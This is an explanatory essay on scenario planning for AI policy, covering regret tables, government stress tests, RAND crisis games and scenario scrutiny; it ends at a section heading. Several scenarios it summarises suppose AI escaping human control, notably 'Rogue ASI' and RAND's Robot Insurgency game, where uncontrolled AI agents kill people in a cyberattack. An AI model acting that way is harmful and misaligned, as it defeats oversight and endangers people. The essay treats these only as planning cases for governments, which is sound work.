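# Scenario methods in AI forecasting and governance planning: how judgments of plausibility depend on theory

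## What a scenario is and how it differs from a forecast

Scenario planning is a method for making decisions when nobody can predict the future with confidence. Planners write several accounts of how events could go and examine how a decision would turn out in each. The method grew out of American military research in the 1950s and spread to business through the oil company Shell in the 1970s. Governments now use it to make policy on artificial intelligence.

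Suppose a ministry must decide this year whether developers of powerful AI systems will need a licence before they release them. One adviser expects AI to outperform skilled professionals at nearly all desk work before 2040. Another doesn't expect this until after 2065. Neither view is eccentric. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a June 2026 survey in which the median expert, assuming such AI arrives at all, placed its arrival in 2050, with a 25% chance that it comes by 2039 and a 75% chance that it comes by 2065. That leaves a 50% chance, on the same assumption, that it arrives outside this 26-year range.

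The date is only one of the unknowns. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* adds that nobody knows who will own the most advanced models, how safe they will be, how people and firms will use them, or what relations between states will look like by then. Given all this, it would be odd to write the licensing rule for 2050 because 2050 is the median. The median is the middle of the experts' uncertainty, and there is no assurance that anything will happen near it.

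### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, usually with a probability or a date. A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could unfold, offered without claiming that it will. The same sentence can be used for either. If an adviser asserts that "AI does most office work by 2039", that is a forecast, and it will turn out to be right or wrong. If a ministry adopts the sentence to see what a licensing rule would do in such a world, it is part of a scenario, and it is not refuted if AI does little office work in 2039. The scenario can still be a bad one if it contradicts itself, could not really occur, or has no bearing on the ministry's decision.

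Spaniol and Rowland (2019), in *Defining scenario*, collected more than 400 full and partial definitions of "scenario" and found more agreement than the field's complaints about confusion would suggest. They concluded that scenarios are possible and plausible stories or narrative descriptions of the future and the external forces at work in it, and that they come in sets whose members are meaningful alternatives to one another. The European Environment Agency similarly defines a scenario as a "consistent and plausible picture of a possible future reality" that bears on a policy debate. Both definitions use the word "plausible", whose meaning scholars dispute.

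A scenario set is the small group of scenarios that planners choose to represent the whole range of futures. Planners begin with driving forces, the factors that shape events, such as the price of computing power, public trust in AI, and export controls on chips. Some driving forces are fairly easy to project. Most of the people who will graduate in computer science in 2030 are already in school, so a ministry can estimate their number. Other driving forces are critical uncertainties, which planners judge both important to the outcome and hard to predict, such as whether AI systems will soon do most AI research. The scenarios in a set differ in how these uncertainties turn out.

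Scenarios are meant for deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities, the causal model or even the list of possible outcomes. Under ordinary uncertainty, a ministry that knew the odds would not need scenarios, because it could weigh each outcome by its probability and pick the rule with the best expected result. The Hudson Institute's *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* illustrates the difference with gambling. Someone who bets on fair dice or a horse race can work out or guess credible odds. In the extreme case of what the essay calls *terra incognita*, the gambler may not know how many dice are in play, which horses are running, or what counts as winning.

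Forecasts can still have some value under deep uncertainty. According to the same essay, the most an analyst can usefully do may sometimes be to poll people of good judgment for their subjective probabilities, which is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute does. The ministry can both read the survey and write scenarios, but it cannot treat the survey's percentages as it would the odds on a pair of dice.

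### Three questions about the future

Some researchers use "scenario" more broadly. *Scenario types and techniques* (Lena Börjeson and colleagues, 2006) sorts scenario studies by whether the user wants to know what will happen (predictive), what can happen (exploratory) or how to reach a chosen target (normative).

The expert survey on AI timelines is predictive, and so is any projection of what will follow if a near-term event occurs, such as a ban on chip exports. Scenarios can also serve as the answer options in a forecasting survey. The Forecasting Research Institute once asked respondents to choose among a slow, a moderate and a rapid scenario for AI progress by the end of 2030. A critic objected, in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's...*, that nobody could choose "none of these". This is a serious objection to a forecasting question, because the answers can be read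 as probabilities only if the options cover every possibility. A set of planning scenarios can leave out some possible futures and still help the ministry, as long as the rule would not fail badly in any of the futures left out.

Exploratory scenarios describe what can happen. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five, which it calls "plausible and stretching". Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026) summarises them as ranging from slowing progress with less disruption than people expected to progress that takes off and transforms the economy. Exploratory scenarios can also come from outside government. For *Anticipating Impacts* (2023), Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger gathered short stories from 119 residents of EU countries about how generative AI could harm the news five years on. The researchers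 asked for stories that were both creative and plausible, then sorted the harms they described.

Normative scenarios start from a goal. A ministry might decide that by 2035 every powerful AI system on the market should have passed an independent safety inspection, and then work backwards to find out when inspectors would have to start training and which treaties would have to be in force. The goal may be quite improbable. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future* gives world government and total arms control as examples, and defends such exercises as a way to direct attention to something unlikely but very important.

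Exploratory scenarios matter most for the licensing decision because the ministry wants to know how its rule would fare in circumstances it does not control. Börjeson and colleagues count predictive studies as scenarios because many practitioners use the word that way, but they note that Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, early scenario writers, would have rejected this usage.

### What Kahn and Wack wanted from scenarios

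Kahn was a strategist at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advised the US Air Force. According to the European Environment Agency, RAND researchers in the late 1950s were defining states of the world in which rival weapons systems or strategies would have to perform. Spaniol and Rowland pass on the story that the humorist Leo Rosten suggested the name "scenario", a film term that Hollywood had dropped in favour of "screenplay", and that Kahn liked its emphasis on storytelling over forecasting.

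There had never been a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so Kahn had no record from which to calculate odds. Millett (2014) writes in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios* that Kahn convinced the Air Force, by laying out alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union, that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes, some preferable to others. He insisted that the paths were hypothetical and gave them no probabilities. *The Use of Scenarios*, from the Hudson Institute, the think tank Kahn later founded, describes scenarios as artificial case histories that partly make up for a shortage of real ones. Writing a scenario also forces an analyst to work through details that he could skip in a more abstract study.

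The same text considers the objection that scenarios may be so far removed from reality that they mislead. It replies that critics can hardly be certain a scenario is divorced from reality when nobody yet knows what that reality will be. This is true, but the same reply could defend any scenario. The text's recommendation to criticise particular scenarios as unrealistic, rather than the method itself, is better, but it requires someone to judge which scenarios are unrealistic.

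At Shell, Pierre Wack and his colleague Edward Newland turned scenarios into a tool of corporate planning (Harvard Business Review, 2013). Wack's objection to forecasts was more specific than Kahn's. In *Scenarios* (1985), he argued that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will resemble today. Managers come to trust them because this is often correct, but forecasts fail at major shifts, when a company most needs warning. In the summer of 1981, for example, the median forecast of five prominent economic forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

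Wack wanted to change how managers saw the world, rather than give them better forecasts. To do this, he separated what was uncertain from what was already settled. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, for example, a flood will almost certainly reach Benares within about a week. Wack called such consequences "predetermined". By 1973 his team had concluded that a sharp rise in oil prices was predetermined, though its timing and size were not.

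The price shock came that autumn. The team's 1972 scenarios had roughly anticipated the event but placed it in 1975. The warning had little effect at first, and Wack estimated that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. His article is the best-known evidence that scenarios work, but it is a retrospective account by the man who ran the exercise.

### Two ways to build a set

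In *The current state of scenario development*, Bishop, Hines and Collins (2007) counted 23 variations of technique for developing scenarios. Two approaches are enough to show how most sets of scenarios are made.

The two-by-two matrix belongs to the "intuitive logics" school, which grew out of scenario work at Shell and relies on group discussion and interpretation, where other schools use computer simulation. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, describe it as the standard method in many fields and divide it into eight stages. Participants choose an issue, list its driving forces, and group these into clusters of cause and effect, each leading to an outcome. For every cluster they name two outcomes that are "extreme, yet still plausible". They then pick the two clusters that combine the greatest uncertainty with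 the greatest impact and use them as the axes of the matrix. For the licensing rule, the axes might be the pace of AI progress (stalling or accelerating) and access to the best models (a handful of firms or anyone with a computer). Participants write a short description of each of the four quadrants, then a full story.

Wack had tried such a grid in France, with large or small supplies of natural gas on one axis and a liberalised or unchanged oil regime on the other. He found that combining two obvious uncertainties produced only obvious and conflicting strategies, which were of little help. He kept using scenarios, but came to see exploratory sets like this one as a first step towards understanding the forces behind the uncertainties.

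Morphological analysis uses many more factors. Planners list the factors, give each one several possible values, and consider every combination. Six factors with three values each yield 729 combinations, which is too many to read, so planners instead check the 135 possible pairs of values and rule out those that cannot occur together. Ruling out a single pair removes 81 of the 729 combinations. The planners then choose a few scenarios from the remaining combinations. FoAM's *Scenario methods*, which summarises the scheme of Börjeson and colleagues, lists morphological analysis among the techniques for checking consistency.

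Whether a planner finds it plausible to combine "investment in AI collapses" with "AI progress accelerates" in one scenario depends on how they think AI development works. The two statements do not contradict each other, but a planner who believes that progress comes from ever larger computers will reject the combination as incoherent, while one who believes that a few clever ideas could substitute for a great deal of hardware will keep it.

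### Theory and the judgment of plausibility

Beliefs of this sort are theories in a broad sense. A theory here is any general claim about how AI development or society works that leads to expectations about the future, even if no one has written it down. Examples include "more computing power brings more capable AI", "new technologies take decades to spread through an economy", and an official's unspoken assumption that governments act only after a disaster.

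One of Shell's 1972 scenarios illustrates such claims. It described a future in which oil supply simply kept up with demand. Wack's team included it to discredit it, and called it the "three miracles" scenario. The first miracle was that every oil province would yield the reserves this future required. Shell's exploration staff gave each province about a 30% chance of doing so, but only a very small chance that all of them would. (With just three provinces and independent finds, the chance would be under 3%.) The second was that producing countries with more revenue than they could spend would keep pumping as much oil as consumers wanted. There would also be no spare capacity, so the third miracle was that no war, accident or surge in demand would ever require it.

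Only the first of these verdicts involved anything like a calculation, and it used probabilities, which Kahn had kept out of his scenarios. The second rested on the theory that states follow their own economic interest. Wack had good reasons for that theory, since he had compared each producing country's reserves with its capacity to spend the proceeds. But a manager who believed that producers would keep doing what the oil companies wanted would have found the scenario ordinary. Before 1973, many at Shell took continued expansion for granted.

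Wack also noticed that the same managers were comfortable with uncertainty about drilling. They couldn't know what a well contained before drilling it, but they could draw on geological theories and compare similar rock formations. The early scenarios gave them no such theories or comparisons. The ministry's advisers are in a similar position with AI, for which nobody has a theory as settled as petroleum geology.

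*The Use of Scenarios* says that to seem plausible, a scenario must start from a reasonable version of the present and match how analysts and policymakers expect people to behave. It also warns against keeping to the most plausible cases, because events often occur that most observers would have thought implausible beforehand. Following the first piece of advice would give the ministry scenarios that reflect what its advisers already believe, while following the second without limit would give it no reason to exclude anything. In practice, someone decides which scenarios are plausible enough to include, and the licensing rule is then judged against those scenarios.

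## How AI policies are tested against scenarios

A stress test examines how a policy would perform in each scenario of a set. The Government Office for Science's *Policy Stress-testing (Windtunnelling)* (2024), a template for British civil servants, presents the test as a grid, with policy options down the side and four scenarios across the top. Officials mark each cell "Robust", "Modify" or "Will not work". Every mark depends on reasoning about what people would do in that scenario.

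### Testing the licensing rule

The ministry starts by stating what its licensing rule is meant to achieve, specifically enough that people could tell if the rule failed. One such aim is that no developer releases a system that could help an amateur build a biological weapon. "Make AI safe" is too vague, because no event would clearly count as failure.

Officials then suppose that the rule is in force in a scenario and work out what would happen. Three of the five worlds in the Government Office for Science's 2026 set show how this works. In "Slow Burn", AI progress slows and ordinary security measures contain most harms, so the rule mainly makes firms pay for inspections of systems that pose little danger. In "Open Frontier", progress also slows, but capable models are widely available and security measures are less effective. Licensing developers would not stop a criminal who had downloaded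 a model the year before. In "Take-Off", AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks while developers race one another and neglect safety. The most dangerous use of a new system might then occur inside the company that built it, months before release, so a rule that applies at release would come too late.

The office left UK government policy interventions out of these worlds so that officials can add their own and avoid testing a policy in a world that already contains it. Officials therefore have to work out for themselves how developers and other governments would respond to a policy.

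The third step is to record how the rule fails, not only whether it does. In Open Frontier it regulates the wrong people, and in Take-Off it acts at the wrong moment. These failures need different repairs, but a single mark of "Will not work" would hide the difference. New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) advises officials to ask what might "break" a policy and how they would notice. It also warns that people who apply policies to scenarios are prone to confirmation bias. For example, an official who has spent a year drafting the rule may write "Modify" where an outsider would write "Will not work".

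One way to limit this bias is to decide beforehand what will count as failure. In *Stress-testing university AI governance*, Poudyal (2026) did this for five universities in Western Australia. He or she tested each university's public documents against 15 scenarios, 75 cases in all, to see whether the documents led to an accountable decision. A case counted as unresolved if the documents named nobody with the authority and the criteria to decide, however good their principles were.

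Of the 75 cases, 55 were unresolved. The documents provided a usable route in 16 of the 25 cases where AI only assisted a person, in four of the 25 where a person delegated a task to it, and in none where it acted on standing authority, for example by representing a student at an appeal. However, Poudyal did all the scoring alone, including scoring how plausible the scenarios were. Fixed rules determined the verdicts from the scores, but choosing the scenarios and assigning the scores still required judgment.

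In the last step, the ministry amends the rule, hedges against its failure, or drops it. It could amend the rule to cover the use of powerful systems inside the companies that develop them. It could hedge by keeping the rule unchanged and training a team to respond to any dangerous system the rule misses. If neither option is feasible and the failure would be severe, the ministry should probably look for another policy.

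### Regret and the choice of scenarios

Most policies do well in some scenarios and badly in others, so a completed grid rarely shows a single best policy. The ministry needs a rule for comparing the rows. One common rule uses regret, the difference between what a policy achieves in a scenario and what the best available policy would have achieved there.

Suppose the ministry can wait, license the developers of the most advanced ("frontier") systems, or build response capacity by hiring experts and preparing emergency plans. Officials score each option from 0 to 10 in three futures, in which AI progress slows, continues at its present rate, or takes off. A takeoff is a rapid acceleration of AI progress, usually attributed to AI systems doing AI research. The scores below are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

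| Policy | Slow | Continued | Takeoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 9 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (8) | 8 |
| License frontier developers | 3 (6) | 5 (2) | 8 (0) | 6 |
| Build response capacity | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 4 (4) | 4 |

In the slow future, waiting scores 9, the best result available. Licensing scores 3 there, so its regret is 6. The ministry repeats the subtraction in the other columns and chooses the policy with the smallest maximum regret. Response capacity has the smallest, at 4. It scores best in only one of the three futures, but it is always close to the best, so it is a fair example of a robust policy, one that performs acceptably across the scenarios considered.

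If an adviser persuades the ministry that takeoff is implausible and the ministry deletes that column, the largest regret from waiting falls from 8 to 1. Waiting then wins, because the largest regret is 2 for capacity and still 6 for licensing. If the ministry instead keeps takeoff and deletes the slow future, licensing wins, with a largest regret of 2 against 4 for capacity and 8 for waiting. Any of the three policies can therefore come first, depending on which scenarios the ministry includes, even though the scores stay the same.

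A different rule for comparing the rows helps only partly. Suppose the ministry chose the policy with the highest worst score. If takeoff were removed, it would still choose capacity, whose worst remaining score is 7, over waiting, whose worst is 6. But if the slow future were removed instead, it would switch to licensing, whose worst score is 5 compared with 4 for capacity.

Waiting can look best even if the ministry believes takeoff is possible. Suppose it weights the scores by probability and treats the slow and continued futures as equally likely. Waiting then has the highest expected score if the probability of takeoff is below about 11%, licensing if it is above about 43%, and capacity if it is in between. An adviser who calls takeoff "implausible" might mean that it has a 10% chance or that it cannot happen. Others can dispute a 10% estimate, but an official who deletes the takeoff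 column removes the estimate before anyone has discussed it.

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* that the US government used 15 scenarios to work out which emergency capabilities the country needed, and that 12 of them concerned terrorism. The resulting list of capabilities leaned towards terrorism at the expense of other threats.

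Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, advise planners to concentrate on scenarios that are plausible, consequential and challenging, especially where preparation is lacking. They add that planning for harder scenarios has often produced tools that also work in easier ones. If this were generally true, the ministry could prepare for takeoff and not worry much about having left out the slow future. It may well be true of emergency plans, but it is false of licensing in the table, which does best in takeoff and worst in the slow future. A real licence could easily perform the same way.

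### Tests against published scenarios

The Government Office for Science wants British government departments to use its five scenarios as a common baseline. It suggests using them to test policies, check whether existing plans would survive an unexpected shock, plan for contingencies, and give early warning. Because the scenarios are deliberately broad, each department is supposed to write more detailed versions for its own field and ask what each scenario would mean for its work.

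The office declined to estimate how likely each scenario is, which fits Herman Kahn's practice and avoids an argument the office could not settle. But a department whose policy works in four scenarios and fails in the fifth still has to decide how much the failure matters, and that can require the probabilities that scenario planners set aside at the start. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning for AI, admits that a strategy will probably work in some scenarios and not in others, and that planners will then have to decide which group of scenarios is more likely.

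Convergence Analysis also describes a study in which Hua and Belfield asked how well the EU could enforce its existing competition law under different paths of AI development. They chose five variables, including the speed of development and the number of leading developers. The values of these variables can combine in 486 ways, far too many to reason through, so they mostly examined one variable at a time. This can miss effects that appear only in combination. For example, slower AI progress may seem preferable when considered alone, but faster progress might be better if making AI safe turned out to be easy.

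The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, ran the most systematic scoring exercise of this kind for Europe. Its *AI Preparedness* uses five scenarios: Plateau, Big AI (a few firms dominate), Arms Race (between the US and China), Diplomacy and Takeoff. CFG began with more than forty policy options from its own earlier research. Evaluators rated each one for urgency, political tractability, difficulty of implementation and robustness across the scenarios. They also stated their overall confidence in each option and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept twenty options that did well across the scenarios, giving extra weight to confidence and votes. If three or more evaluators saw a serious downside in a particular scenario, CFG flagged the option as potentially controversial.

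The twenty policies include paying AI experts in government nearly what industry pays, funding research on AI safety, and using AI to defend critical infrastructure from cyberattack. Another is a unified European capital market, which CFG rates as very urgent, politically hard and difficult to implement. CFG calls it "critical" in Big AI and Arms Race, "essential" in Takeoff, "important" in Diplomacy and "valuable" in Plateau. Because all these ratings are favorable, a finance ministry can't learn from them what would make the policy fail, or in which scenario it would regret a decade of political effort on parts of it such as insolvency law.

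Scoring the options separately also ignores how they depend on one another. CFG warns governments against choosing only some of the options, because missing components "undermine the whole". A jointly governed European AI laboratory, for instance, would need computing power that another option on the list is meant to provide. The laboratory's robustness would then depend on whether the other measure passes, which a score for the laboratory alone doesn't capture. CFG also says it prefers robust and tractable measures to highly scenario-specific ones. That preference is sensible for a general list, but it disadvantages any measure that would be nearly useless in four futures and indispensable in the fifth.

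The Canadian government took part in a shorter, one-day exercise. On 26 March 2025, about 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister and cabinet, convened them with the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five futures for 2030. In one, AI progress stalls. In "Precarious Precipice", AI is advanced and mostly controllable, but society has become vulnerable by depending on it. The other three involve artificial superintelligence, AI that far surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks. In "Hypercompetition", rival actors each control their own superintelligence, in "Hyperpower" a single actor controls it, and in "Rogue ASI" nobody does.

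The report matches each future with its own response. If progress stalls, governments should promote the use of AI and strengthen cyber defences. If rivals control superintelligent systems, governments should cooperate to reduce the risk of war. If such systems might escape control, governments should cooperate to prevent anyone from building them. This shows officials how much the right policy varies with the future. A full stress test would instead take one response, such as promoting the use of AI, and follow it through all five futures.

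Cass-Beggs and da Mota conclude that governments must prepare for a full range of futures, including superintelligence within five years. They chose their five scenarios to illuminate "largely neglected risks", which is a good reason to include three kinds of superintelligence. Because they chose the scenarios for this reason, the prominence of superintelligence among them is not evidence that it is coming. The case for preparing rests on the report's separate arguments about the rate of progress, the money invested and the stated views of credible scientists.

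### RAND's crisis exercises

In all these tests, people reason about a policy from outside the scenario. RAND, the research organisation where Kahn developed his scenarios, also runs "Day After AGI" exercises, which place people inside the scenario. Some researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every intellectual task at least as well as a human. Others define it by its ability to reach superhuman levels quickly.

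*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise for 10 to 16 participants, who need no preparation. They play senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present. Participants discuss what to recommend to the president, then discuss it again after learning that the situation has changed. Notetakers record the arguments, and RAND analysts compare the notes from several runs.

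RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025. In it, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the game, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried it out and are spreading around the world. In each run, the response participants preferred depended on who they thought had attacked. If they blamed China, they wanted to mobilise in case it moved against Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China's rapid help to lock down networks, and the US could hardly do both.

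Participants also looked for "no-regret" options, meaning responses that would be worthwhile whoever was to blame. They suggested strengthening the cyber defences of infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. They used the term more loosely than the table above uses "regret", because nobody scored these measures against alternatives, and isolating a data centre would still have a downside if it turned out that it had not been compromised.

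The "Two Moonshots" scenario produced a different kind of disagreement. Participants first learned that China had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached it already and asked for government support. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs. Participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to act, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response that would bypass the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China.

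These participants had all received the same scenario. Someone who thinks of AGI as a very good office worker can expect a rival to catch up without disaster, while someone who thinks of it as a system that soon makes itself superhuman may believe that a few months' lead is decisive. So officials in a ministry can agree on a set of scenarios and still disagree about what would happen in them. Beliefs about AI affect both which columns go into the grid and the scores in the cells.

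Participants' proposals also depend on the crisis they face in the exercise. After Robot Insurgency, they wanted ways to shut down particular machines and trace an attack to its source. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) instead lists enhanced biological surveillance and early-warning systems. A government with a limited budget would want to know which capabilities it needs in many different crises.

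### Planning for capabilities

Defence and emergency planners already use capability-based planning, in which they work out what a government would have to be able to do in each of many crises, without first ranking the crises by likelihood. Mengesha and colleagues support this approach with the example of Covid-19. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's national risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the people preparing for it did not anticipate a virus that could spread from people without symptoms.

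Their August 2026 paper adapts the method to four classes of AI threat: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyberattacks. For each class, they chose three either-or dimensions, such as whether anyone intended the harm and whether many actors or only a few had access to the AI system. They then looked for scenarios to fit all eight combinations. They wanted variety, so they did not try to pick the most likely cases.

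A capability in this method is an action paired with a target, such as "contain" and "deployed AI systems". For each scenario, raters answer yes or no to whether the capability meets a need in the crisis, whether a competent government could assemble it in time without preparation, and whether the response would fail without it. They then rate its effectiveness and its side effects from 1 to 3. The ratings stay separate, so governments with different priorities can apply different rules to them. One government might look for capabilities that help in many scenarios without serious side effects, while another might want only those that could stop a crisis outright.

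In a trial, the authors rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list, with at most two ratings of each. Under most rules, the ability to mobilise institutions and the ability to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top. If a full study confirmed this, a government could start work on both before deciding how much risk to accept. The ranking changed when the authors counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Institutional mobilisation then qualified in 4% of scenarios, while the containment of deployed AI systems qualified in 32%, the highest share.

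In the pilot, the number of indispensable capabilities each scenario required varied about as much within a class of threat as between classes. The authors infer that a scenario's dimensions matter more for planning than its label. If they are right, having one "AI cyberattack plan" would be a mistake, since a cyberattack by a single state and an accident involving thousands of users might need very different responses.

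The pilot is too small to establish this finding. The variation within a class could come from inconsistent ratings or from real differences between scenarios, and with at most two ratings per capability it is hard to tell which. The classes also seemed to differ from one another, as some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities while the biological ones required few. The authors call their results illustrative.

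They also compared their scenarios with the five worlds of the Government Office for Science and judged that each scenario could occur in at least two of them. They conclude that the British government cannot dismiss the crises as outside its own stated range of uncertainty. This fairly answers an official who regards the exercise as science fiction. But most of the scenarios fit Take-Off better than Slow Burn, which rules out most of them. An official who expects Slow Burn could accept the comparison and still think the government should spend the money on something else.

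Mengesha and colleagues give every scenario equal weight, and they acknowledge that the mix of scenarios in the collection then acts as a hidden set of weights. Adding explicit weights would bring back the predictions they wanted to avoid. The dimensions at least let a critic see what the collection covers and propose a different collection.

### Scenario scrutiny

A ministry can also ask a policy's supporters to supply the scenario. The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems greatly accelerate AI research. Its *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes that anyone who advocates an AI policy should try to write a plausible future in which the policy makes the world better. The group regards failure to write one as a serious warning sign. Success is only a minimum requirement, and a policy that meets it may still not deserve adoption.

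The exercise makes the author ask repeatedly what happens next. Someone who calls for "democratic, multinational development" of AGI may find they have no idea which countries would take part or who would decide. A strategist who wants to beat China to AGI has to explain what the US would do with its lead before China caught up. An author who describes an international agreement on AI safety has to account for governments that would like to break it. The AI Futures Project also asks whether the imagined world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every actor is doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing.

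The group found a flaw in one of its own plans this way while writing a scenario in which the US and China agree to pause AI development before AI can outperform the best human programmers. A robust agreement would need technology for checking that neither side was cheating, much of which did not exist. The group revised an earlier part of the story to include a crash programme to develop this technology, and changed its policy priorities accordingly.

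Other examples are more contentious. The AI Futures Project argues that retraining is a bad response to AGI, because AI could soon do the new jobs too. It also considers laws that make developers liable for harm caused by their systems. In *AI 2027*, a fictional American company called OpenBrain has an AI that speeds up its research fifty-fold, but it does not know whether the system is safe. A Chinese competitor is two months behind. OpenBrain can press on and risk losing control of the AI, or stop and lose its lead. The AI Futures Project thinks liability might have prevented some risky products earlier but would not resolve this dilemma.

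One objection to scenario scrutiny is that the verdict depends on what the author already believes. Someone who mainly fears that criminals will misuse AI can write a coherent future in which courts survive, companies fear lawsuits, and liability works. The AI Futures Project anticipates and accepts this objection, but replies that scenario scrutiny lets people argue concretely about which futures are more plausible. It worries instead about people who themselves expect a dangerous race and still recommend liability.

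The reply is partly right, but scenario scrutiny is more reliable for some flaws than for others. A plan that consists only of pleasant words, or that depends on a technology its author forgot to include, is flawed whatever one believes about AI. A reader can see that the pause lacked a means of verification without sharing the AI Futures Project's expectations. The case against retraining, however, depends on how quickly AI and robots would take over manual work, and the case against liability depends on a fifty-fold acceleration of research. A reader who rejects those premises learns what the group believes but gets no reason to drop either policy.

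The equilibrium test also relies on a theory. One reader commented under the essay that governments often act from pride or whim, and cited American tariffs. The essay allows for actors who fail to pursue their own interests if the author explains why, but someone still has to judge whether the explanation is believable.

The group suggests a further check for policies that are only meant to help a little. The advocate writes down the future they expect, finds that the policy makes no difference there, and then changes the story until it does. How much the story has to change is a rough measure of how much the policy depends on special circumstances. The ministry could apply this check to its licensing rule. If the rule matters only when every leading developer is based in one country and none uses its best system privately, the ministry should know that before it drafts the law.

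The AI Futures Project also acknowledges a drawback of writing detailed scenarios. People tend to judge an event more likely when they can easily imagine it, so an author may come to believe in a future because they have described it so carefully. Readers also can't tell from a polished story which details the author is sure of. The group therefore recommends writing several scenarios and preferring policies that work in many of them, so the ministry still has to decide which scenarios to use.

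### Evidence that the exercises improve decisions

There is little direct evidence that testing AI policies against scenarios leads to better policy. A convincing study would take officials who face the same decision, assign some at random to a scenario exercise, and compare what the two groups decide. The exercises run by CFG, CIGI and RAND had no such comparison group. Even with one, researchers would find it hard to judge which decisions were better, because most of the crises the exercises cover have never occurred.

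The available evidence mainly concerns use. The Government Office for Science reports that departments across government have used its earlier scenarios and that there is regular demand for them. Girven, one of the RAND researchers, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of participants' time by about October 2025, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of simulations in the hundreds. These figures show that busy people think the exercises are worth attending, but not that the exercises improve policy.

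Girven describes the runs as a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, which is a reasonable description of what they measure. If groups with different members keep asking who is responsible for an attack, RAND has learned something about what officials would want to know in a crisis, but not whether knowing the answer would lead them to choose well. Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policies to later analysis of more runs.

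Reports that an exercise changed people's minds are somewhat better evidence. The AI Futures Project changed its priorities after noticing that the verification technology was missing. But the people reporting the benefit had run the exercise themselves, as with Wack's account of Shell.

Scenarios can also make planning worse if nobody revises them. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the American planning scenarios of the mid-2000s kept shaping the list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed. A ministry that adopted five AI scenarios in 2026 and was still using them in 2032 could make the same mistake.

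RAND could collect better evidence without much extra work. At the end of the second turn, its facilitators already ask participants to review their recommendations from the first. Researchers could record how often participants change their advice, and compare that with how often a similar group does after only reading the same facts in a briefing paper. The comparison would show whether taking part in the exercise changes people's advice more than reading does, though not whether the new advice is better.

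## What it means to call a scenario plausible

If an adviser persuades the ministry that takeoff is implausible, waiting becomes the best policy in the regret table, so it matters what he means by "implausible". He may mean that the takeoff story contradicts itself, that it could not happen, that nobody has given a good reason to think it could, or that it is unlikely. He may also simply dislike it. Each possibility needs a different reply.

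### Consistent, possible, plausible, probable and desirable

A scenario is internally consistent if no part of it contradicts another. Suppose a story set in 2030 has an AI system on Mars that answers questions from people on Earth within a second. The story doesn't contradict itself, but it describes something impossible, because a radio signal takes at least three minutes to travel each way.

A scenario can be possible without being plausible. For example, no law of nature rules out every AI developer in the world deleting its models on the same day in 2028, with no legal requirement, agreement or accident to prompt it. But few planners would include this in a scenario set, because nothing they know about companies would explain it.

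A plausible scenario can be improbable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) presents four classes of scenario that the OECD developed for AI progress by 2030, and calls all four plausible. In one of them progress stalls, perhaps because larger training runs bring diminishing returns or because investment drops sharply. The appliedAI Institute's *Preparing for the Age of AI* (2026), an outlook for European decision-makers, puts the probability of a similar plateau over 36 months at 5%. The two documents cover slightly different periods, but their judgments would be compatible even if the periods matched, because an outcome with a 5% probability is still possible.

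Desirability is separate from the other four properties, because people can want something impossible, and probable or even certain events can be unwelcome. The appliedAI Institute, for example, expects fraudulent messages to become more convincing even if AI reaches a plateau, and expects worse attacks if it doesn't.

Most of the dispute is about where to draw the line between possible and plausible scenarios. Planners can check a scenario for contradictions and have an agreed mathematics for probability, but they have no such tools for plausibility. A good test case for the rival accounts is a takeoff scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and make ten years' progress in one. The scenario is coherent and breaks no known law of nature, but nothing like it has ever happened.

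### Evidence that a scenario could occur

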